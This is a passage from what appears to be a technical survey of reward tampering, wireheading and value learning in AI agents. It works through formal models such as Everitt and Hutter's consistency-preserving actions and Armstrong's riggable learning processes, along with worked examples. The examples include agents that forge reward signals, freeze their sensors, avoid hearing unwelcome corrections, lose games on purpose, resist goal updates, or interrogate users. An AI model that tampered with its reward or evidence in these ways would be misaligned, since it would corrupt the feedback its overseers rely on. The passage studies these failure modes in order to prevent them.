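Hudson's transformed goal scores each route by what it would be worth if the agent refused updates, whether or not the agent actually refuses. It then adds a small bonus δ for accepting them. Going straight and accepting scores 0.9 + δ, pressing the button and accepting scores 0.8 + δ, and going straight and refusing scores 0.9. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It receives the score when it chooses an action and gives no weight to later scores, so it has no reason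 to preserve its goal.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that it performs as well as the original goal until the first update request. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself. The performance result also requires that an action have the same effects on the rest of the world whichever goal the agent has, much like the assumption that the reward function is private. Blocking updates by any other means must lower the agent's utility at least slightly, since otherwise the agent would be indifferent to doing it.

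A further theorem shows that the agent cannot raise the reward for an action by using that action to change the goal or how the goal is evaluated, because it receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. This holds even for an agent that has mistakenly learned to value the reward itself. Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible agent may still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

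*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the older idea of judging changes by present values into a training procedure. When an experience's reward differs from what the agent predicted, the agent simulates training with and without that experience. It then scores both resulting policies with its present estimates of reward and long-term value, and learns from the experience only if doing so does not lower the score.

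If those estimates are always within ε of the true value, the agent will reject any experience that would make its policy worse by more than 2ε and accept any that would improve it by more than 2ε. This guarantee depends on accurate estimates, so the agent needs initial data without reward hacking to learn what progress on the task looks like.

The procedure protects the agent's values, but it also depends on accurate predictions of what will happen. In one test environment, the agent waters tomatoes and can step onto a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Opryshko and colleagues give the procedure a model of this environment that still represents correctly which tomatoes are watered when the agent is on the bucket.

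## Treating reward as evidence about an unknown utility function

Most of the agents discussed so far start with a utility or reward function that somebody wrote, and a foreseeing agent will protect that function even if it is wrong. Value learning removes the need to write the function in advance. The agent is uncertain about the true utility function, *u*\*, which is the one its designers or users want maximised, and learns about it from evidence. For example, a person who cannot define an apricot for a computer can still press a button when they see one, and the agent can treat each press as evidence about *u*\*.

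### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed value learners in *Learning What to Value* as a replacement for reinforcement learning. The designers supply an account of what counts as evidence about the utility function, and the agent works out the rest. This account consists of a set of candidate utility functions *U* and a rule P(*U* | *h*) that gives each candidate a probability after any history *h*. The agent values an action *a* at

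Σ P(*h*′ | *ha*) · Σ P(*U* | *h*′) · *U*(*h*′),

where the first sum runs over complete future histories *h*′ and the second over the candidates.

The agent evaluates a future history using the weights it will give the candidate utility functions at the end of that history, when it knows more. A forum post on Dewey's design, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates why with a sandwich-delivery drone. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the correct utility function depends on which. Suppose the drone can find out where the customer is, but doing so lowers utility by 0.05. If the drone judges plans by its present weights, flying to either place is worth 0.5 and finding out first is worth 0.45, so it flies without finding out. If it judges them by the weights it will have later, finding out first is worth 0.95.

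The post also observes that the formula is simpler than it looks, because the second sum depends only on *h*′ and so is itself a utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a learning rule inside its utility function. Like any such agent, it gains nothing by rewriting that function, but it resists forged evidence only as well as its learning rule does.

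Suppose the rule treats a press of the button as evidence that the user likes the plate as it is. The agent does not know whether the user wants an apricot there, which takes work, or wants the plate empty, which takes none. If the agent can send the button's signal itself while the plate is empty, it can forge evidence about its task. Applying the rule, it will then conclude that the user wants an empty plate, and it will have full utility without having moved an apricot.

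*Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing for this problem by asking whether an agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. Its example is an agent that learns from human feedback to flag pictures of handwritten nines. If the agent scores its actions with the utility function it will later have learned, it may well expect to gain, because people with different brains would give it different feedback. The post concludes that such a design has a problem even if the agent only ever flags pictures.

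### Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) looked for conditions under which an agent has no motive to manipulate what it learns about values. His example is an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which function is correct.

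An agent that judges its later actions by its present values will not ask whether cakes or deaths are right. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5. Dewey corrects this mistake by using the weights the agent will have later. One cake is worth 1 to an agent that has learned cakes are right, and three deaths are worth 3 to an agent that has learned deaths are right. Asking is then worth 2 on average, more than the 1.5 for not asking.

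But later weights create a different problem if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its probabilities stay at one half until it hears them say so. Asking is now worth 1, because the agent will certainly end up baking one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent deliberately avoids finding out. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would want to hear "cake" and would give up some utility to get somebody to say it.

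A Bayesian cannot treat facts this way, because its current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it might hold later. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values and calls this conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate *u* and every action *a*, the probability the agent expects to give *u* after taking *a* must equal its current probability for *u*. The agent can still learn, since asking may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand.

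Armstrong shows that this condition is too weak when the evidence mixes facts with values. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it should make cake or death. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it considers cake and death equally likely to be right, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that the hard one is right, it will make one of that, for a utility of 1, so it would prefer not to listen. The condition still holds, because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard one and the expected probability that each is right stays at one half. The stronger version requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". An agent that satisfies it and can predict the source's statement already believes that cake is wrong if cake is easy, so it loses nothing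 by listening.

Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the stronger condition may be too strong to be useful. He offers a cruder design that compensates the agent for changing its values. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, it receives a fixed adjustment that subtracts the utility it expects from *v* after the switch and adds the utility it would have expected from *u* without one. If these expected utilities are 4 and 10, its total after switching is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as if it had not switched, so it neither resists the switch nor tries to bring it about. However, the agent also has no incentive to learn, and it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

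### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter turned conservation of expected ethics into a restriction on what an agent may do. In value reinforcement learning, the agent receives an ordinary reward and uses it to learn *u*\*. Their example is the chess player whose evaluator is a judge. The agent makes a single choice, after which events follow in this order:

1. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to an environment state *s*, made up of the inner state *š* (here including the board) and the delusion function *d*.
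2. The judge looks at the state and emits the inner reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*), for example −1 if the agent has lost.
3. The agent receives the observed reward *r* = *d*(*ř*), which equals *ř* if the sensor works.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. One is the predictive distribution *B*, which represents its beliefs about what will happen. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of observing reward *r* in that state. Any reinforcement learner that plans with a model has something like *B*.

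The utility distribution *C* concerns what is valuable. *C*(*u*) is the prior probability that *u* is the true utility function. From it the agent can compute

*C*(*r* | *s*) = the total prior probability of all functions *u* with *u*(*s*) = *r*.

If the agent loses a game with the sensor fixed at 1, *B*(1 | *s*) is 1, because the agent can see what it has done to the sensor. But *C*(1 | *s*), the probability that losing is really worth 1, should be low.

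After observing *r* in state *s*, the agent discards every utility function that gives *s* some other value, and rescales the rest:

*C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*) if *u*(*s*) = *r*, and 0 otherwise.

This is Bayes' rule for a judge who always reports the true utility. Strictly, the agent should apply it to the inner reward, but it never sees that, so it uses the observed reward. An action's value is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by what the agent will then believe about utility:

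*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all *s*, *r* and *u*.

### Why learning alone changes nothing

An agent that maximises *V* without restriction looks as if it cares about chess, since *V* averages *u*(*s*) and reward enters only as evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that it is an ordinary reward maximiser. Take any state *s* and observed reward *r*. The only utility functions that survive the update are those with *u*(*s*) = *r*, so their average value for *s* is *r*:

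Σ *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*) = *r*, summed over all *u*.

Substituting this into the value formula gives

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *r*, summed over all *s* and *r*,

which is the expected observed reward. The agent believes whatever the signal tells it about the state it is in, so raising the signal is as good as improving the state.

The proof assumes that at least one candidate function allows the reward the agent observes. Otherwise *C*(*r* | *s*) is 0 and the update divides by zero. The worked chess example below shows that this exception affects how the agent cheats.

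### Actions that preserve consistency

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent choose only among actions that they call consistency-preserving. An action *a* qualifies if

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that *a* might lead to. In each of those states, the reward the agent predicts must have the same distribution as the utility it thinks the state has. Among the actions that pass, the agent takes the one with the highest *V*.

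The proof that this removes the incentive to wirehead takes two steps. The first shows that a permitted action cannot shift the agent's expected beliefs about utility. In any state *s* it might reach, the average later probability of a function *u* is

Σ *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*), summed over all *r*

= Σ *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u*) · [*u*(*s*) = *r*] / *C*(*r* | *s*)

= Σ *C*(*u*) · [*u*(*s*) = *r*]

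= *C*(*u*).

The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The second line uses the update rule. In the third line, *B*(*r* | *s*) and *C*(*r* | *s*) cancel because the action is consistency-preserving. The last line holds because *u* gives *s* exactly one value, so the bracket is 1 for exactly one reward. The result is conservation of expected ethics, and it holds separately in every state the action might lead to.

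The second step puts this average into the value formula:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all *s* and *u*.

The observed reward no longer appears in the criterion for choosing actions. Among permitted actions, the agent prefers those that lead to states it currently estimates to be good, just as an agent with a hand-written utility function would.

The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. A self-deluding agent would be like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

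An agent could also maximise the last formula directly, without the test. If the prior *C*(*u*) stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If its designers updated the prior after each reward, the agent's goal would change slightly at every step, and each version of the agent would have a reason to stop the next from learning. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by defining value through the later beliefs *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*), which average out to the prior when the action is permitted.

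The test only requires designers to query two probabilities and compare them. They do not have to list the actions that count as tampering or determine whether an opaque neural network represents its sensors as intact.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter work through a small example with rewards −1, 0 and 1. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and can also set the sensor to any delusion function. It considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 to the neutral position. The true one, *u*₁, has prior probability 2/3 and gives −1 to losing. The other, *u*₂, has prior probability 1/3 and gives 1 to losing.

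The unconstrained agent loses the game and fixes the sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under *u*₁, so the agent becomes certain of *u*₂, under which losing is worth 1. A plain reward maximiser could equally well have fixed the sensor at 1 in the neutral position. The value learner has to lose, because the neutral position is worth 0 under both candidate functions and a forged reward of 1 there would support neither.

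For the constrained agent, losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails the test because *B*(1 | *s*) is 1 but *C*(1 | *s*) is 1/3.

Everitt and Hutter add that two delusions, one that always reports 0 and one that flips the sign of the reward, pass the test in both positions. By their own definition, these delusions pass only in the neutral position, where both candidate functions give 0, so *C*(0 | *s*) = 1. Both delusions also report 0 there, so *B*(0 | *s*) = 1 and the distributions match.

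After a loss, *C* gives probability 2/3 to −1, 1/3 to 1, and nothing to 0. A sensor that always reports 0 makes *B*(0 | *s*) = 1, which doesn't match *C*(0 | *s*) = 0. A sign-flipping sensor turns the likely −1 into 1, so *B*(1 | *s*) = 2/3, but *C*(1 | *s*) = 1/3.

| Action | Expected observed reward | Expected utility under the prior | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, sensor working | 0 | 0 | Yes |
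| Neutral, always 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Neutral, sign flipped | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Neutral, always 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Lose, sensor working | −1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, always 0 | 0 | −1/3 | No |
| Lose, sign flipped | 1/3 | −1/3 | No |
| Lose, always 1 | 1 | −1/3 | No |

The theorem is unaffected because it concerns only actions that pass the test, but the difference matters to anyone implementing the test. If the sign-flipping sensor passed after a loss, the agent would value that action at 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−1) = 1/3, more than the neutral position is worth, and would lose on purpose.

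If the two utility functions have equal prior probability, the sign flip passes the test after a loss, because rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely with or without it. The agent has no incentive to choose the flip, since losing is worth 0 either way. If it chose the flip anyway, it would receive the judge's −1 as 1 and become certain of the wrong function. The test removes a motive for delusion but does not guarantee that what the agent learns is true.

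### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also ran the two designs in a simple simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four delusion functions. These functions left the reward unchanged, flipped its sign, always set it to −3, or always set it to 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. Each agent chose which state to go to.

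The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent first had to work out *C*, which Everitt and Hutter did not give it directly. They told it that two particular states were undeluded. In such a state the predicted rewards should reflect the utility functions alone, so each reward *r* gives an equation:

*B*(*r* | *s*) = Σ *C*(*u*) · [*u*(*s*) = *r*], summed over all *u*.

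The unknowns are the prior probabilities *C*(*u*). In the chess example, an undeluded loss is enough to determine them, because a predicted 2/3 chance of −1 can only come from *u*₁. The neutral position gives no information about them, because both functions predict 0. In the simulation, one state gives seven equations for ten unknowns, so the agent needs at least two states. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover *C* to high precision.

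Under most settings, only actions that led to undeluded states passed the test. The sign-flipping sensor usually failed because the prior was lopsided, as in the chess example.

The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how often they would hold. Everitt and Hutter built *B* from a prior over the same ten utility functions, so a matching *C* was certain to exist, and the agent already had the complete list of candidates.

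### What the theorem assumes

The method requires *B* and *C* to agree in every undeluded state. Designers could start from *B*, as in the experiment, by running the agent in a laboratory where they are sure the sensor works and solving for *C*. Or they could start from *C* and build *B* to match, but they would have to specify how each state distorts the reward, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most contexts. They point out that a designer who could specify these distortions would hardly need the test, because the agent could then estimate the inner reward and maximise that.

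Agreement also requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to contain the same information about the judge. Suppose its predictive model learns, from watching other people's games, that judges always give −1 for a loss. For an honest loss, *B*(−1 | *s*) rises to 1 while *C*(−1 | *s*) stays at 2/3, so the loss fails the test even though the sensor is fine.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that at least one action passes. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the equality must hold in every state the action might lead to, however improbable. If every action carries a one-in-a-million chance of knocking a cable loose and leaving the sensor stuck at 1, every action can fail and the agent has no permitted option. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the condition could hold on average instead.

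The value formula suggests how much a looser condition would cost. As long as some candidate function allows each reward the agent might see, *V*(*a*) exceeds the action's expected utility under the prior by exactly

Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · (average reward under *B* in *s* − average reward under *C* in *s*), summed over all *s*.

The difference is at most two millionths for the loose cable, since rewards lie between −1 and 1, and 4/3 for losing with the sensor fixed at 1. A designer could therefore permit any action whose difference is below a small tolerance. The agent could then gain no more than that tolerance from a delusion in a single choice, though small gains might add up over many choices.

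Another assumption is that delusion happens only if the agent deliberately causes it. This justifies learning from the observed reward as if it were the judge's, since the constrained agent has no incentive to alter the sensor, so it won't, and the two rewards stay equal. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent might still delude itself by accident, or that somebody else might tamper with it. They expect the agent to prefer a working sensor because altering a signal can never make it more informative. But the agent would have this reason only if it could use the information in later choices, and the theorem covers only a single choice.

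The set-up also depends on the judge seeing the state correctly, which fails for a wax apricot. If the designers mistake states with wax on the plate for undeluded ones and derive *C* from them, the agent will learn that the user wants wax. Suppose instead that they supply *C* independently, and it gives only a 0.1 probability that wax is worth 1. An agent that expects the wax to fool the judge has *B*(1 | *s*) close to 1, well above 0.1, so the wax apricot fails the test. A good prior can therefore block some deceptions that lie outside the model, but the designers must first find one, and Everitt and Hutter say that how to specify it robustly is an open question.

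The framework also covers evidence other than numerical rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's utility function from the person's actions, and in one version of apprenticeship learning it can ask the person what to do. Everitt and Hutter represent both by letting *r* stand for an observed or recommended action. Both kinds of agent can have the same motive to alter their evidence. Everitt and Hutter expect that a similar test would remove this motive, but they have not proved it.

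### Utility functions that no evidence rules out

Some candidate utility functions are defined in terms of the reward signal itself. In Everitt and Hutter's counterexample, the function *u*ᴿ(*s*) = *d*(*u*\*(*s*)) assigns each state the reward the agent will observe there. If the candidates include this function, no reward can be evidence against it, because its value always equals the observed reward.

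While the sensor works, *u*ᴿ and *u*\* give every state the same value, so evidence from it does not change their relative prior probabilities. Suppose *u*\* starts with probability 0.99 and *u*ᴿ with 0.01. At first the test still blocks forgery, because for a lost game with the sensor stuck at 1, *C*(1 | *s*) is 0.01 and *B*(1 | *s*) is 1.

One accident would change this if the agent carried its updated beliefs into its next choice. Suppose the sensor sticks at 1 during a game that the agent loses. The true utility function predicted −1, so the agent discards it, which leaves *u*ᴿ with probability 1. *B* and *C* now agree that a stuck sensor brings a reward of 1. Deliberately sticking the sensor therefore passes the test, and the agent gives the result the highest possible value.

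Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions of this kind may have too little prior weight to matter, which may be true in the single-choice setting. Their firmer remedy, used in their formal version of Hibbard's argument, is to admit only candidate utility functions whose value does not depend on the sensor's state. Under this restriction, the theorem rules out wireheading both by steering the evidence and by valuing the signal directly. However, the designer must be able to tell which parts of the agent's state representation describe the sensor, which is part of the work that value learning was supposed to avoid.

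### What the later work found

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) examined how well an agent can learn the true reward when some states corrupt the reward it observes. Their examples include hijacked reward channels and a house robot that finds that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows its environment.

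If nothing is known about the corruption, no agent can do well in the worst case. For any world, there is another in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent acts the same way in both worlds, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the shower's reward is corrupt and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

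A second result assumes conditions much more favorable to the agent. The agent can reach any state and stay there, most states have fairly high true rewards, and it knows that only a few are corrupt. Suppose it has visited ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and knows that at most two are corrupt. It settles in the room with an observed reward of 1. But its observations would be the same if that room's true reward were 0.1 and the room with an observed reward of 0.1 had a true reward of 1. In that case, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step and can never detect the error from its observations.

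This result applies to reward maximisers as well as to Bayesian agents that try to maximise true reward and use the observed reward only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues conclude that these Bayesian agents are "not fail-safe". The result concerns the worst world in the class, and an agent whose prior correctly treats such worlds as rare would do well in most others. But it shows that delusion need not be deliberate, since an agent that does not want to corrupt its reward can still settle in a corrupt state through honest inference.

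According to the paper, the problem arises because an ordinary reward describes only the agent's current state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state's value comes from that state itself. The paper proposes decoupled feedback, which also gives the agent information about other states. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of them corrupt, and in each room the agent receives a report of both rooms' values. If both reports give 0 for the first room and 1 for the second, they must be true, since otherwise both rooms would be corrupt. With ordinary rewards, the agent would learn in each room only that room's reported value, and three different combinations of true rewards would remain possible.

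More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every state's true reward provided it can receive reports about each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With two corrupt states, five sources are enough, because at least three are accurate and must agree. The Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero over time. This result assumes that corruption depends on the agent's state when it receives the report. It doesn't cover a supervisor who misjudges wax apricots everywhere, because all five reports would then be wrong.

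Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report on history-based learners, since superseded by Everitt and colleagues' analysis of reward tampering, extended the consistency test to sequences of actions. It separates the agent's beliefs about the world from those of a reward predictor, which learns the true reward function from data that people provide. A policy passes if, for every candidate reward function, the probability the predictor assigns now equals the probability the agent expects it to assign later. An agent restricted to such policies has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, meaning that it is indifferent between two policies that produce the same actions and observations and differ only in the data they send to the predictor.

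The test can again leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the predictor gives *u*₁ a probability of 2/3 and the agent already knows that the user will confirm it. The agent expects the predictor's belief in *u*₁ to rise to 1 under an honest policy, so the policy fails the test. Everitt and Hutter mention the partial fix of comparing the expected belief with what the predictor would come to believe under some default policy.

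Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent with a single set of beliefs about both the world and the true reward function. It needs no test, because by the law of total expectation no policy can shift its expected beliefs. However, full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable, and engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate parts. Even this agent may come to prefer corrupt states if its data consist only of a reward signal, because "this state is good" and "this state corrupts the signal" can predict the same observations. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich the data must be to prevent that.

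## When the agent can influence what it learns to value

An agent that learns its goal from evidence can learn the wrong one in two ways. It may steer the evidence towards a goal that is easy to satisfy, or the evidence may fit several goals equally well, so that the agent picks the wrong one even without steering. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general account of steering for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

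In their framework, a learning process is a rule P(*R* | *h*) that gives each candidate reward function *R* a probability after any complete history *h*. Like Dewey's value learner, the agent judges a policy by the reward function it will have learned at the end, so whether it has a motive to influence what it learns depends on the learning process.

### Choosing which parent to ask

A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer decides the child's career. Banking is the easier goal. The banker reward function *R*ᴮ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function *R*ᴰ gives a reward of 1, whichever parent the child asks.

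A learning process is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, no choice of policy changes the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. This is conservation of expected ethics applied to the average of the candidate reward functions instead of to the probability of each one.

A process is uninfluenceable if learning about the reward function consists only of learning which world the agent is in. Write μ for a possible environment. There must be a fixed rule P(*R* | μ) that links environments to reward functions, such that for every complete history

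P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*), summed over all environments μ.

The child's process can have both properties, one or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | No |
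| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

With separate coin tosses, the child cannot make a banker's goal more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes *R*ᴮ certain, while asking the father makes *R*ᴰ certain. A fixed rule would have to link this same world to both *R*ᴮ and *R*ᴰ, which no fixed rule can do.

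Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because the agent cannot shift its expected beliefs about the environment. Since the fixed rule links environments to reward functions, the agent cannot shift its expected beliefs about the reward functions either.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. Its reward is 1 if it gets white and white wins, or if it gets black and white fails to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning against a good opponent.

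A partial converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. For every unriggable process, there is then an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after each history, and therefore the same best policies. In the example of the coin-toss parents, the matching uninfluenceable process assigns the odd reward function 3/2 · *R*ᴮ − 1/2 · *R*ᴰ to the world where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of *R*ᴮ and *R*ᴰ to each of the two worlds where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", two worlds remain, and their reward functions average to *R*ᴮ.

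The converse also applies to the chess player, so an uninfluenceable process can also lead the agent to lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability makes the goal depend on the world rather than on the agent's actions, but somebody still has to link worlds to goals sensibly.

### An agent that loses by every standard

Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The agent expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and 1 from asking him, so it asks her. Yet asking her is worse under both functions, since *R*ᴮ gives 9 to asking the mother and 10 to asking the father, and *R*ᴰ gives 0 and 1. The agent prefers asking the mother because it scores that option with *R*ᴮ and asking the father with *R*ᴰ.

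Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some consistent relabelling of its reward functions. Riggability is therefore a fault in the process itself, even when the current reward functions lead to no sacrifice.

### The reward function as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues' analysis of reward tampering describes two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function *R*\*, which it treats as a fixed hidden fact. Whatever the user says or does is evidence about it. After data *d*₁ to *d*ₜ, the probability of a candidate *R* is proportional to

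P(*R*) · P(*d*₁ | *R*, *s*₁, *a*₁) · … · P(*d*ₜ | *R*, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where P(*R*) is the prior and each further factor is a likelihood, the probability that a user with that reward function would produce those data in that state after that action.

The agent cannot change *R*\*, so reward-function tampering is impossible by definition, but the agent can still affect the data it learns from. Everitt and colleagues show that its only instrumental goal concerning the data is to make them more informative about *R*\*. This result assumes that the data are private and uninformative about how the world will change, as was assumed earlier for the reward function, and that no reward depends directly on the data. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible. It would not update its estimate of *R*\* on data from a source it considers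 untrustworthy.

The remaining goal is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing it might forcefully interrogate the user. If every candidate reward function refers only to the plate, none of them penalizes the user's distress.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a related problem in which an assistant and a person share a goal but each sees only part of the state. The assistant interferes when it takes an action that leaves the person with less information about the state than another available action would. An assistant can have reason to interfere even when it shares the person's goal, because it sometimes has to choose between informing the person and having a better effect on the world.

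### Writing the likelihood by hand

The designers of a direct learner have to supply both the prior and the likelihood. The agent cannot learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes *R*\* and so cannot compare the user's data with it. Designers often assume that the user is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the user chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β · value). With β = 2, a user who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one about 88% of the time.

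This assumption describes a person pursuing a goal and does not account for corrupted data. Suppose the plate is empty and the apricot agent considers "apricot wanted" and "empty plate wanted" equally probable. A satisfied user presses the button with probability 0.88, and a dissatisfied user with probability 0.12. If a faulty wire then sends the button's signal, the agent's probability for "empty plate wanted" rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second false signal raises it to 0.98. If the likelihood had included a 0.5 probability that the wire fires by itself, the first signal would have raised the probability only to 0.63.

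An agent that uses the same wrong likelihood to predict the signals has no motive to cause this error, because it doesn't expect the signals to favour either candidate, but it still believes them when they come. The agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correction, if the likelihood wrongly implies that the correction is uninformative.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop one assumption behind such likelihoods, that the person already acts almost optimally. They assume instead that the person is still learning, and either has an average shortfall that shrinks to zero or gradually approaches Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For each case, they prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the person's preferences or show that no guarantee is possible.

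*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) questions whether there is a fixed *R*\* to find. In its model, the AI can influence how a person's reward function changes, and the old and new functions may score the same event differently. Existing training methods may then systematically reward questionable influence. Better inference cannot solve this problem for a direct learner, because its guarantee depends on it being unable to influence *R*\*.

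### The reward function the agent would have been given

The other construction uses a hypothetical, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it must maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it must maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, it again cannot influence its goal. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

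The designer picks a fixed safe policy π and an ordinary learning process, which may be riggable. The new process links each environment to the reward functions that the old one would have produced there under the safe policy:

P(*R* | μ) = Σ P(*h* | π, μ) · P(*R* | *h*), summed over all complete histories *h*.

The right-hand side does not refer to what the agent actually does, so the agent no longer has a motive to steer the reward function, whatever the original process. If the implemented reward function satisfies the conditions of privacy, uninformativeness and dependence on the state, Everitt and colleagues find that the agent has one remaining instrumental goal, which is to make the actual function more informative about the hypothetical one, so interrogation is again possible.

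In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward function for diamonds, and it then gathers diamonds.

The counterfactual design doesn't need a hand-written likelihood, because the agent can learn how the user's corrections come about, as long as the same stable mechanisms operate in the actual and hypothetical cases. But the designer has to choose the safe policy, and the agent may ignore real corrections that this policy would not have prompted. If the apricot agent invents a gripper that bruises fruit and the user objects, the agent may ignore the objection because nobody would have seen a bruise under the safe policy.

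Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent gives the two careers equal weight. Under the safe policy, the agent goes straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career.

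| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
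| The parents agree, by one coin toss | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent can predict the mother's answer but has to hear it before it counts. In the row below, it can predict an unwelcome answer and avoids hearing it. In both cases, the counterfactual agent acts on its prediction without needing to hear the answer. It does better where the parents might disagree partly because of the scoring, which treats the father's answer as correct because a safe policy would have been to visit him.

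Either construction would require designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Even "asking a parent" requires a definition of asking and of a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent, like the one that accepted correction, ignores later changes to its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

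### Two houses with the same observed rewards

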